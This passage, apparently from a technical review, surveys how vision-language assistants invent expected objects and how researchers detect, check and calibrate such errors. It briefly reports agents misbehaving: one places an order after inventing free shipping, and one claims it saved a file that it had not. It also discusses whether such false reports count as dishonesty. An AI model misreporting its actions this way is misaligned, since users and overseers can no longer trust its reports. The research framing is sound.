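Saini and colleagues also tested co-occurrence more directly, using photos that showed a dining table but lacked a common companion such as a person, a cup or a bottle. Removing the top directions cut false reports of these companions by more than half on average. The test is close to the opening case and the result is promising, but it would be stronger with a measure of how often the model still reported cups that were there.

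It is less clear that the method removes a co-occurrence prior. The top directions were nearly the same for every collection of text the researchers tried, and differences in subject matter appeared in the lower ones. When they translated image patches into words, the unmodified model often produced commas and articles, while the modified one produced words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The removed directions therefore seem to carry general features of language, and the model may still associate cups with plates. If so, false reports fell because the image became easier for the model to read, which is arguably better than suppressing the association. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that a few linear directions may not capture the bias for unfamiliar kinds of image.

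### Anchor-Atypicality Sampling

The most direct way to change what a model learns about co-occurrence is to change which objects appear together in its training photos. Copy-and-paste training does this by adding cut-out objects to existing photos, usually choosing them without regard to what is already there. In November 2026, Gairola and colleagues proposed Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, which favours unusual partners. It takes the largest object in a photo as the anchor, a, and picks the type of object to paste, j, with a probability that depends on their NPMI:

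P(j | a) ∝ exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2)

Pairs that never appear together are given an NPMI of −1. In the invented photo collection, a cup has an NPMI of 0.5 with a plate, so its weight is about 2.4. A person has an NPMI of 0 and a weight of 5.8, and an object never seen with a plate has a weight of 33. The method would paste such an object beside a plate about 14 times as often as it would paste a cup. Gairola and colleagues used the method only in the final part of training, together with some generated scenes of odd combinations, and then averaged the resulting model with the original.

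The researchers measured the gap between a model's scores on objects with typical and atypical companions. For the image encoder DINOv3, fine-tuned to classify objects, the gap shrank from 5.5 to 3.9 points on COCO photos. On generated images it went from 22.2 to −0.8 points, so the model did slightly better on objects with atypical companions. The COCO gap narrowed because recognition improved, with scores rising from 79.8 to 80.6 on typical photos and from 74.3 to 76.8 on atypical ones. Mosaic, a method that stitches training photos together, narrowed the COCO gap almost as much, but by lowering both scores.

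Most of this improvement came from pasting itself. XPaste, an existing method that ignores NPMI, reduced the two gaps to 4.1 and −0.7 points. Choosing unusual partners lowered them by only another 0.2 and 0.1 points, although it also raised scores on atypical scenes by about one point. The same software produced the generated training scenes and the generated test images, which may have made the larger figure better than it would be on other images.

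Gairola and colleagues tested the remedy on recognition models, not on assistants. They left out models that write text because web-scale training has already set those models' priors. An encoder trained this way might give an assistant better evidence about a cow on a beach or an empty place beside a plate, but the language model would still have learned from text that tables have cups on them. Nobody has shown that the method reduces an assistant's false reports.

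### The cost of a weaker prior

A prior that is usually right also prevents errors. Suppose a cup on the table is half hidden behind a jug, so the visible evidence counts slightly against a cup, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. With prior odds of 1.5, the posterior odds are 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the assistant correctly reports the cup. With the prior removed, the odds start at 1 and fall to 0.8, and the assistant wrongly says there is no cup.

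The loss may be greater for questions that require knowledge as well as sight. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, penalised words whose probability hardly depended on the image. On a test of university-level questions, their method scored 23.3% in science, compared with 32.0% for ordinary sampling, though its overall score barely differed from that of another standard decoding method. Chemistry answers often depend on facts that no picture contains. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites earlier work in which priors similarly helped with high-level reasoning but often misled models on perception tasks. Ideally, a developer would weaken the prior only for claims about what is in the picture, but none of these four methods does so reliably.

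In descriptions, the usual drawback is that models leave out real objects. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that most of the remedies it compared reduced the share of real objects that models mentioned. Contrastive decoding was an exception on LLaVA-1.5, where it raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.1%, which is consistent with its tendency to produce more "yes" answers. Methods with equally low rates of false objects can also differ greatly in usefulness. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), one of two such methods covered 50.8% of the objects in the photos and the other only 34.9%.

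Even a remedy with no such drawback would leave part of the problem. If it works on the opening photo, the assistant drops the false report and answers, "a plate, a fork, a knife and a napkin." But the user can't tell whether the assistant found no cup or couldn't check because a jug blocked the view. A model trained with HalluVL-DPO may say that there is no cup if the question assumes one. But its training pairs teach it to judge whether an object is there, not to say when the photo doesn't show enough to tell.

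## Checking claims against the image or the screen

The remedies so far change what an assistant is likely to write. Another approach checks each statement in the assistant's draft against the image or screen before the user sees the draft. A co-occurrence prior may still put a cup into the draft, but the statement about the cup then has to pass this check.

### From a draft to single claims

Suppose the draft for the opening photo reads, "The fork is to the left of the plate. The napkin is red. There is a cup on the table and a spoon under the napkin." A language model splits this into four claims, and a checker looks for evidence for each.

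| Claim | What the checker finds | What to do with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The fork is to the left of the plate | A fork and a plate in those positions | Keep it |
| The napkin is red | A blue napkin | Correct it to "blue" |
| There is a cup on the table | A clear view of the table, with no cup | Delete it, or write that there is no cup |
| There is a spoon under the napkin | A napkin large enough to cover a spoon | Hedge it or delete it |

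The photo contradicts the claim about the cup but neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the spoon. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), which judges statements against images, has a separate label for each of these cases and a third for support. A checker that can only answer "true" or "false" has to treat the two claims alike.

Splitting can also change a draft's meaning. If "a chef is cooking" becomes "there is a chef" and "there is food", both new claims may be true even if the chef isn't cooking, and the error goes unchecked. The instructions in *Atomic Visual Entailment* are therefore to use as few claims as possible and to keep a clause whole if splitting it would distort the meaning. *IntroConformal* (2026) takes the riskier step of restating hedged claims as direct assertions before checking them. "There may be a cup behind the jug" would become "there is a cup behind the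 jug", and a checker that found no cup could then reject a claim that was appropriately hedged in the draft.

The checker also needs a standard for what counts as support. *BalCapRL* (2026) counts a claim as supported if a person could point to the thing itself or to visible evidence that justifies the claim. For example, puddles justify "the road is wet", but a place setting doesn't justify "there is a cup".

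*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes a full version of the procedure for captions. A vision-language model receives the image and each claim with the question "True or False?", and the probabilities of the two words give the claim a score:

h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

The small number ε keeps the logarithm defined when "False" is the more likely answer. With natural logarithms, a claim with probabilities of 0.90 for "True" and 0.10 for "False" scores 0.22, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 2.30. Claims that score above a threshold count as false, and a language model rewrites the caption without them. The method either keeps or removes each claim, so it removes an uncertain mention of a cup when "there may be a cup" would have been accurate.

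### Checking with an object detector

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for correcting finished drafts. It uses an object detector, a program that outlines objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score. GPT-3.5 lists the main objects in the draft and writes questions about them. The detector, Grounding DINO, counts the objects, and another model answers questions about colours and other attributes. GPT-3.5 then revises the draft to fit these findings and adds each object's coordinates so that readers can check the evidence.

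On POPE's adversarial questions, the published rates imply that LLaVA's false reports fell from 57 to 24 out of 150, while the number of real objects it confirmed fell from 127 to 116 out of 150. The corrected answers separated present from absent objects better than the drafts did, with d′ rising from 1.33 to 1.74. The three other models tested had very different drafts but ended up with almost the same scores as LLaVA, so the final answers evidently came mostly from the detector.

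After correction, the four models still made 20 to 26 false reports about expected objects, compared with 5 to 10 about random ones. The detector may have had the same bias toward expected objects as the models. But much of the difference could come from the wrong and ambiguous labels that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE, which would affect about 14 of these 150 questions.

### COAD: using the detector while writing

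Woodpecker corrects a false object after the assistant has written it, when it may already have led to other false objects. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces Causal Object-Aware Decoding (COAD), which uses the detector earlier.

The detector, RTMDet, examines the image once and gives a probability for every type of object it knows. For a photo of someone cutting a pizza, it gave 0.89 for a pizza, 0.18 for a knife and 0.09 for a fork. A fine-tuned copy of LLaVA-1.5 receives this list together with the image and the text so far. At each step, COAD combines the copy's scores for the next word with those of the original model:

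new score = (1 + α) × score from the fine-tuned copy − α × score from the original

The original LLaVA wrote that the person was using a knife and fork, but COAD's caption mentioned neither. The formula resembles contrastive decoding, but it compares runs with and without the detector's findings instead of runs with clean and noisy photos.

Tan and colleagues assume that the fine-tuned copy is a mixture of the original model and an ideal one, with a share γ coming from the ideal. Solving for the ideal model gives the formula, with α = (1 − γ)/γ. They set α to 1.5 for captions and 0.1 for POPE. If the mixture were real, the copy would be 40% ideal when writing captions and 91% ideal when answering POPE's questions. It seems better to regard α as a setting they tuned for each task.

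COAD reduced the share of captions with a false object from 29.6% to 5.3%, and the share of mentioned objects that were false from 9.9% to 3.4%. When Tan and colleagues kept the formula but fine-tuned the copy without the detector's findings, 18.1% of captions had a false object. When they used the findings but took words directly from the copy, without the formula, 10.8% did. The detector, the formula and ordinary fine-tuning therefore all contributed to the reduction.

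These results don't include coverage. In all nine pairs of short captions printed in the paper, COAD's caption is shorter than LLaVA's, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. COAD also improved much less on yes-or-no questions. On POPE's adversarial set, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.8%. The implied false report rate fell from 31.2% to 27.9%, but d′ rose only from 1.71 to 1.74.

A simpler variant, which puts the detector's findings into the prompt and needs no fine-tuning, had a higher F1 score on those questions (85.8, compared with 81.2 for COAD). Tan and colleagues still preferred COAD because the simpler variant was more sensitive to detector errors and less reliable for captions.

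COAD runs at a little under half the speed of the original model on one graphics processor. Its larger limitation is that its detector recognizes only a fixed list of objects. A detector with no category for candles can't flag an invented candle, and CHAIR would not count the error either.

### Cropping and looking again

A model can use a crop-and-zoom tool to check a claim about any kind of object. In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), the model specifies a region, and the tool returns that region as a new image, which the model can crop again.

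Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, studied 2,753 wrong answers by three open models that zooming in on the right region had corrected. To test whether the zoom had supplied new detail, they enlarged the pixels the model had already received. When the first view contained only a seventeenth of the original pixels, this alone corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, while enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%. The detail was often already in the model's input but spread over too few patches to be usable, so a second look at the same picture can be a worthwhile check.

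However, Ge and colleagues chose the correct region for the model. They also left out the questions that the model answered correctly before zooming in and incorrectly afterward. There were between 3 and 53 of these in each test condition.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, let models choose whether to use a vision tool. Access to the tool raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 53.0% to 61.2%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had never trained with it, from 48.4% to 42.2%. Reinforcement learning then improved both models, but over 70% of the measured change also appeared when they answered without the tool, so most of the improvement did not come from better checking.

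Ma and colleagues then examined 99 questions that the trained Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after zooming. It had cropped the wrong place in 52 of them, but in 37 the crop clearly showed the answer. In another sample of 100 errors, all made without the zoom tool, the model should have used it in 82.

Neither study tested absent objects, which have no region to crop. To confirm that a table has no cup, the model has to search the whole table, and every crop is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose it divides the table into nine pieces and has an independent 3% chance of wrongly detecting a cup in each. It would then report a cup on 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, of tables without one. But cropping could also reduce false alarms, because a piece that shows only tablecloth no longer contains the plate that suggests a cup. A test on tables without cups would show which effect is larger.

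### Asking a model to check

A language model can judge claims that no detector covers, such as whether a chef is cooking. The simplest method is to show the model the image and the draft and ask for corrections. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B check its own captions this way in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*. The share of captions with a false object rose from 7.0% to 8.0%. This increase is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that self-correction makes captions worse, but self-correction clearly didn't help.

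They suspect that a model reading a draft about a cup becomes more inclined to see a cup. Their own method, TIGER, therefore lists the facts in the image before any draft exists. It then lists the claims in the draft separately and compares the two lists:

risk = (1 − support) + λ × conflict

Support measures how closely a claim matches a fact in the image list, with some credit for well-supported claims about the same things. Conflict measures how strongly any fact on the same topic contradicts the claim, and λ sets the weight given to conflict. The model rewrites only the riskiest claims. This reduced the share of captions with a false object to 5.0%. For three commercial models, including GPT-5.5, the relative reductions were 38% to 67%. Qwen2.5-Omni takes about 199 seconds per image with checking, compared with 38.5 without it.

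In TIGER, the same model writes the draft and lists the facts in the image. The method keeps the draft from influencing the check, but the co-occurrence prior can still influence it. If the prior makes a cup likely, the model could include one in both the draft and the list of facts when the image has none.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images, then judge their own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five. After allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had produced the answer itself.

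When the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases, so a new conversation is not an independent check. The rates are probably lower for photos of dining tables, since Jin and colleagues found fewer false acceptances on general images than on medical ones. The errors may also have had causes other than a co-occurrence prior, such as poor vision.

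Using a different model to check the claims should help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, on text-only problems, models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own model family. Checkers from other families helped more, especially those least similar to the model that wrote the solution.

### What a shared prior costs

Suppose an assistant's drafts contain 100 false claims. A checker that misses 20% of them leaves 20. If it shares the assistant's prior and misses 60%, it leaves 60. The calculation is simple, but the miss rate has to come from the right claims:

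false claims left = false claims in the drafts × P(checker accepts the claim, given that the assistant invented it)

A checker's overall error rate doesn't give the probability that it will miss a false claim the assistant makes. It might miss 20% of false claims about random objects such as umbrellas and 60% of those about cups. An assistant with a strong prior rarely reports an umbrella that isn't there, so nearly all its false claims would be of the kind the checker misses most often.

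Adding a second checker helps only if it catches false claims that the first misses. If each checker misses 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4 of every 100 false claims get past both. If the second checker instead misses 60% of the false claims that the first missed, 12 get past both.

The risk applies to detectors too, even though they write no text. Grounding DINO, the detector in Woodpecker, scored 6.3 points lower in Gairola and colleagues' tests on objects without their typical neighbours. To measure how often it also confirms expected objects that are absent, a developer can run it on the assistant's false claims about such objects and on an equal number of false claims about random objects.

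Another check is to ask the model where the object is. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asks several times and tests whether the answers point to the same region. If the model puts a cup on one side of the plate in one answer and on the other side in the next, the cup is probably invented. But if the model mistakes a sugar bowl for a cup, its answers would agree on the location and the error would pass the check.

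### Checking a screen

Software offers a kind of evidence that photos lack. A web page has underlying code that lists its text and buttons, and many phone and desktop applications provide similar interface data. A program that searches this data for the word "shipping" has no expectation of finding it. In the earlier checkout case, where an agent ordered a kettle after inventing free shipping, three checks could have helped:

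- **Interface data:** before the agent relies on free shipping, its software searches the page's code for a shipping line. This also covers parts of the page that are out of view. However, the code may contain text that the page isn't displaying, such as a free-shipping message for larger orders, and it may lack text that is part of an image.
- **A fresh screenshot:** the software waits until the page stops changing and captures it again. This protects against an outdated view. But the same model reads the new picture, so a prior could produce the same false report.
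- **Read-back after an action:** once the agent has ordered, it opens the shop's order record and finds a total of €46, not €40. This would correct the false summary but comes too late to prevent the purchase. Reading back a form before submitting it is safer.

Of the 40 agents that Shao and colleagues examined for tool failures, 58% relied only on screenshots, 15% only on interface data, and 27% on both. Agents that used only interface data tended to treat a new copy of the page's code as proof of progress. One browser agent could send more than 530,000 tokens of page text to a model with a limit of 128,000, which is a good reason to have ordinary software search the text.

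Many agents also don't check the result of an action. In skyvern, another agent, the function that performs a browser action marks it as completed without looking at the page again. Shao and colleagues wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for missing checks of this kind. On 20 other agents, it found 86 of 112 known defects, and 64 of its 150 warnings were false alarms.

Their work catalogues defects but doesn't compare how many false reports each check would prevent. A tester could make that comparison in the dummy shop described earlier by running the same altered pages with no check, with a fresh screenshot, with a search of the interface data and with a read-back, then counting the false statements that reach the user in each case.

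### Deleted truths and things not found

A checker also rejects some true claims. If the drafts contain 900 true claims as well as the 100 false ones, a checker that wrongly deletes 5% of the true claims removes 45 of them.

| | Misses 20% of false claims | Misses 60% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims deleted | 80 | 40 |
| True claims deleted | 45 | 45 |
| False share of what remains | 2.3% | 6.6% |

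The checker that shares the prior still lowers the false share from 10% to 6.6%, but it deletes more true claims than false ones.

Jin and colleagues also developed a stricter check, MirageCheck, in which the model first gives a rival to its original answer. MirageCheck then turns the difference between the two into a neutral question about the image, which the model answers without seeing either earlier answer. The original answer is accepted only if this new response supports it. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 39.5%, but the published averages imply that the check also rejected 38% of the right answers, compared with 16% for plain self-checking.

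A checker is most likely to delete claims about small and half-hidden objects, because it has trouble finding them. A detector that relies on which objects usually appear together would probably also miss a saddle on a dining table more often than a chair beside the table. A checker that used this detector could then delete true claims about unusual objects and keep false claims about typical ones, making descriptions more ordinary than the scenes.

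The loss is worse if the system turns a failed search into a denial, as Woodpecker does by recording "There is no {name}" whenever the detector finds nothing. How much a failed search proves depends on how likely the detector was to find the object if it was there. For example, the earlier prior odds for a cup were 1.5, and a detector might wrongly report a cup on 5% of tables without one. If it finds 90% of cups in plain view, a failed search lowers the odds to 1.5 × 0.10/0.95 = 0.16, a probability of 14%. If it finds only 40% of cups behind a jug, the odds are 1.5 × 0.60/0.95 = 0.95, and the probability is still 49%.

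Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent only when the search would very probably have found it if it were there. For a photo of a table, this means that the whole table is in view and any cup on it would be large enough to detect. For a checkout page, it means that the page has finished loading and the search covers all of it.

### What the user learns from a check

If the system silently deletes the cup, the description becomes more accurate, but the user still can't tell whether the assistant looked for one or which of the remaining claims passed a check. Beyond removing a false statement, a silent correction does little to make the report honest.

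Users can judge a report more easily if it describes the check: "I can see a plate, a fork, a knife and a napkin. An object detector found no cup, but a jug hides part of the table." The coordinates that Woodpecker attaches similarly help users check claims that an object is present. An absent object has no coordinates, but the assistant can say which area it searched.

Assistants should offer this information unprompted, because users seldom check for themselves. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed novices making charts with conversational AI and recorded only three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions. It recommends showing independently derived views of the same data, along with their sources, and warns that views can be consistent with each other without being correct. "Two checks confirmed the cup" would mislead a user if both checks came from the model that wrote the draft, so the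 assistant should also say what did the checking.

The description of the check must also be true. A language model that writes it from memory could report a search that never ran, just as one screen-reading agent said it had saved a file when it had not. The software should fill in the details of the check from its own log. In the checkout case, the log might support this message: "I searched the whole page and its code and found no shipping cost, so I haven't placed the order."

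## Making the assistant signal its uncertainty

A check can leave a claim undecided, for example when a jug hides the place where a cup would stand. The assistant can then tell the user how sure it is, but this helps only if it expresses more doubt about claims that are more likely to be false.

### Calibration and three signals of doubt

An assistant is calibrated if about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the claims into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps:

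ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share true in b − average confidence in b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and n is the total. An assistant can have an ECE of zero even if its confidences never help the user tell a real cup from an imaginary one. This happens if 70% of its claims are true and it attaches a confidence of 70% to every one. A second measure, AUROC, detects this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

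The confidence can come from three sources:

- **Word probabilities:** the probability the model gave to "cup" when it wrote the word.
- **Stated confidence:** a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is.
- **Readings of internal activity:** the output of a separate program, or probe, that predicts from the model's internal vectors or attention weights whether a claim is true.

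Word probabilities take little compute to obtain, but they measure confidence in a choice of word, which can differ from confidence that the object is present. In the first decoding example, the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.46 and "glass" 0.30. Those values could reflect fairly high confidence that something to drink from is there, with uncertainty only about what to call it.

Confidence scores can also be useless in practice. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recorded them for 2,000 answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the balanced question set VQAv2 (2017). The average confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were correct. Every answer fell in the top confidence bin, so a warning triggered by low confidence would never have appeared.

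Another option is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), step-by-step reasoning usually made a score based on word probabilities less calibrated, but it improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons. Agreement is a weaker guide for expected objects, because a co-occurrence prior can produce the same error every time. Most false objects recurred in the earlier test with several prompts per image.

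### Asking the model how sure it is

Many models report far too much confidence when asked how sure they are. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test with images, had models choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it. GPT-4.1 averaged 96.8% confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 48.2 percentage points. The reasoning model o3 averaged 56.7%, with an ECE of 17.7 points, and was also more accurate.

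*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference on exam questions, videos, factual questions and mathematics. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.7 to 24.2 points for o3 and from 22.5 to 54.9 for GPT-4.1. Accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about figures, o3 scored 50.0% and GPT-4.1 47.9%, but GPT-4.1's ECE was twice as large.

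Models also received the same content as a picture and as text. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 21.6 points with pictures and 13.1 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was 43.1 with pictures and 20.0 with text. For o3, the error was lower with pictures (3.7) than with text (8.1). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were not about absent objects.

The closest evidence on absent objects comes from *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which measured stated confidence on POPE. For InternVL2-8B, the ECE was 7.0 points with random absent objects, 13.3 with popular ones and 18.5 with expected ones.

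The other models don't show this pattern clearly. Phi-3.5-vision's ECE rose from 18.0 to 37.7 points between random and popular objects, then barely changed, which suggests it was overconfident about common objects in general. Qwen2-VL's figures are hard to interpret because its most confident answer was correct at most 11% of the time, far below chance on yes-or-no questions. Some of the rise in InternVL2's ECE may also come from wrong or ambiguous labels in POPE, which are more common for expected objects.

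### How a good average can hide the problem

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, all with a stated confidence of 90%, and 900 of them are true. It looks perfectly calibrated. In this invented case, the claims fall into two groups:

| Claims stated at 90% | Number | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported by the image | 800 | 768 | 32 | 96% |
| Expected objects with weak evidence | 200 | 132 | 68 | 66% |
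| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The assistant's confidence is 6 points too low for the first group and 24 points too high for the second. These errors cancel out across all the claims, so the ECE is zero. But the second group contains a fifth of the claims and more than two thirds of the false ones. A user who hears "90%" about a half-hidden cup will expect such claims to be wrong one time in ten, but they are wrong about one time in three.

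A co-occurrence prior could produce this pattern by keeping the assistant's confidence high when the picture shows little. Testers should therefore measure calibration separately for expected objects. They can group claims by the object's NPMI with the rest of the scene and by how clearly the photo shows the relevant area, without knowing which claims are true. With 200 claims, a share of 66% has a margin of error of about seven points, small enough to reveal a 24-point gap.

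The tester also needs a group of unexpected objects with equally weak evidence. If 66% of the assistant's claims about those objects are also true, it is overconfident about unclear pictures in general, and expectation isn't the cause.

If the software can recognise the second group while the assistant is running, a developer could lower the assistant's stated confidence for that group from 90% to 66%. That number would be correct for the group as a whole, but it wouldn't separate the 132 real objects from the 68 false ones.

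### Training better confidence

Zhao and colleagues covered the object in a photo with varying amounts of noise and trained models to state lower confidence as the noise increased. After training, InternVL2's calibration error (ECE) fell from 18.5 to 12.9 points on expected objects but hardly changed on random ones.

The method has two weaknesses when the cup is missing. The image has no cup region to cover with noise. Training also sets the target confidence to 0% at maximum noise, even though the hidden object may well be there.

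Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to output separate confidence scores for vision and reasoning. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one, so 0.3 for vision and 0.9 for reasoning give 0.45.

The training data had no labels for whether the model had seen the image correctly. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a substitute:

visual certainty = log(change when most of the image is masked) − log(entropy)

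The first term measures how much the model's word probabilities change when the software hides 80% of the image patches. The entropy is high when the model spreads probability across several words. If a model is almost as likely to write "cup" with most of the photo hidden, its visual certainty is low, as it should be in a test for a prior. However, a true claim about a very predictable object could also score low.

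On 13 tests, the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 42.1 to 9.8 points, while its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. If the original model was overconfident throughout, the rise in accuracy could account for about 21 points of the 32-point drop in ECE without any change in stated confidence. But AUROC also rose, from 0.52 to 0.76, so the model's stated confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

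Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* whether this confidence depends on what the model has written. They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and asked the model for its confidence again. The confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons with the original 4B model, and in 82% to 90% after the calibration training.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the answer, confidence hardly changed in 58% to 72% of comparisons before training and 78% to 89% after it. A model might rightly ignore a false description of the image, because the image was still available, but that doesn't justify ignoring a change to the answer itself.

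The trained model also wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57.2% of its responses, but its confidence did not systematically fall after them. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without examining the particular question. The tests were mostly mathematical, but a model that did this with photos could easily miss the difference between the two groups in the table.

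### HaloProbe

HaloProbe, which Zohrabi and colleagues introduced in April 2026, estimates the probability that each object named in a description is real. It combines two small networks:

1. The first network reads the model's internal activity as it writes the object's name. For LLaVA-1.5, this includes how strongly each of 1,024 attention heads draws on the image and how widely its attention is spread, at this step and the next. The network also receives the word scores, the word's position and how often the object has come up.
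2. The second network sees only the position and the number of mentions. It learns how often objects with those values are real.

More than 84% of the objects in the training descriptions were real, so a network could do well by calling everything real. It could also rely on position alone, because false objects tend to come late. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the first network's training data so that real and false objects were equally common at each position and number of mentions. The second network then restores the true proportions. If f is the first network's probability that the object is real and g is the second's, then:

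odds that the object is real = f / (1 − f) × g / (1 − g)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule in the earlier cup example. Suppose the internal activity gives f = 0.25 for "cup". If the word comes late, with g = 0.75, the odds that "cup" is correct are 1/3 × 3 = 1, so the probability that it is false is 50%. If the word comes early, with g = 0.95, the odds are 1/3 × 19, or about 6.3, and the probability that it is false falls to 14%.

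The design follows from the earlier finding that real and false objects differ little in average attention once first mentions are separated from repeats. Average attention is therefore a poor signal of whether an object is real, but the pattern across individual heads can still carry some information.

On LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe classified 90.0% of mentions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.935. After the objects it flagged were removed, 19.4% of descriptions on average still contained a false object. That figure rose to 36.1% when HaloProbe did not use position and repetition, but only to 22.0% when it did not use the detailed attention features.

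HaloProbe may give a "cup" mentioned late in a description a low score partly because of its position, whatever the photo shows. Using position helps find errors, but the score could be wrong for an assistant that describes things in a different order. HaloProbe also doesn't use co-occurrence counts, and high accuracy does not prove that its probabilities are calibrated.

HaloProbe also works on newer models. When GPT-5 removed the objects that HaloProbe flagged as suspect from Qwen3-VL's descriptions, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 24.8% to 12.2%, with no loss in a score that combines accuracy and coverage. The edited descriptions did not mention the deletions. A developer could instead use HaloProbe's scores to decide which claims to hedge.

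### What Mirage Probes label

HaloProbe learns from labels for whether an object is in the photo. Labels are harder to assign in *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), which tries to detect whether a model that has an image is answering as if it had none.

They reworded each question four times and ran every version with and without the image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity score above 0.7), they labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer when run without the image, they labelled the response given with the image "non-mirage-like". They then trained probes on pairs of responses with the same image, nearly the same question and opposite labels.

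On three sets of questions combined, a simple probe of the model's internal activity was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that saw only the words of the response was right 64.9% and 52.2% of the time, so using the internal activity improved accuracy only a little.

The labels are a larger problem than the accuracy. Suppose a model guesses "yes, there is a cup" without a photo, then gives the same answer when it receives a photo with a cup. That second answer gets the label "mirage-like" even if the model examined the photo carefully. Another model might report that the photo is missing, then invent a cup when it receives a photo of a table without one. Its false report gets the label "non-mirage-like".

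Probes that used the difference in internal activity with and without the image did much better, at 91.8% and 77.4%. But the labels also depended partly on the run without the image, so these probes may partly detect whether the model answered or refused. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their results correlational. The probes can identify responses worth checking without establishing that a particular response ignored the image.

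### Does an internal signal make a false report dishonest?

Suppose a probe finds a signal for "no cup" inside a model that writes "there is a cup". Concluding that the model knows the truth and is being dishonest assumes that the probe reads a belief, that the model can use that belief, and that the belief normally governs what the model reports.

The first premise is doubtful even in a simple case. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open models black images in place of photos. Probes trained on the models' internal vectors could distinguish the black images from the photos with at least 99% accuracy. In eight of the models, they could already do this at the first layer, so they may have detected little more than the effect of black pixels.

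A second measurement is closer to measuring a belief because it concerns what the model is likely to write. Sentences such as "The image is completely black" usually became more probable when the image was black. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the model showed this change and its word probabilities depended on the image, but it still made up an answer. In 47.8%, it declined to answer.

Earlier versions of the paper gave the first figure as 75.9%. That number came from comparing the probability of the model's own response with that of a fixed refusal, and counting the case as a fabrication if the response was more probable. But a model's own response is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when that response is a refusal. Hong and Quan's correction is a good reason to read the responses before drawing conclusions from internal scores.

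Recognising a black image is also different from recognising that a cup is missing. Qwen3-VL-32B made up answers for only 1.1% of the black images, but the published POPE scores imply that it falsely reported 20 of 100 absent objects that would be expected in the scene, and none of 100 random ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made up answers for 45.8% of the black images but falsely reported only two of the 100 expected objects. The samples are small and some labels may be wrong, but a signal for missing images clearly can't replace a signal for missing objects.

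Some evidence supports the second premise. As described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B detected many more false assumptions when asked to look for them than when just answering questions, so models can use some information that they normally don't use. Hong and Quan used their internal scores to select the more reliable half of each model's answers, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points. This shows that outside software can use the scores, but the model itself may not be able to use them while it writes.

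The third premise has the weakest support. In Zhang's patching tests, described earlier, inserting correct middle-layer states almost never changed a wrong answer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), replacing the internal states at every position moved 60% to 84% of answers from what the picture showed to what the prior suggested, and never moved an answer the other way. Damaging the visual information can therefore make a model fall back on its prior, but this doesn't show that an intact "no cup" signal was present and overridden.

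A stronger case would need a signal that appears when the model is shown clear photos without a cup. Strengthening that signal should make the model deny the cup and change its answers to related questions, such as whether there is anything on the table to drink from. If the signal was active when the model reported a cup, it would be more reasonable to call the report dishonest in the stronger sense.

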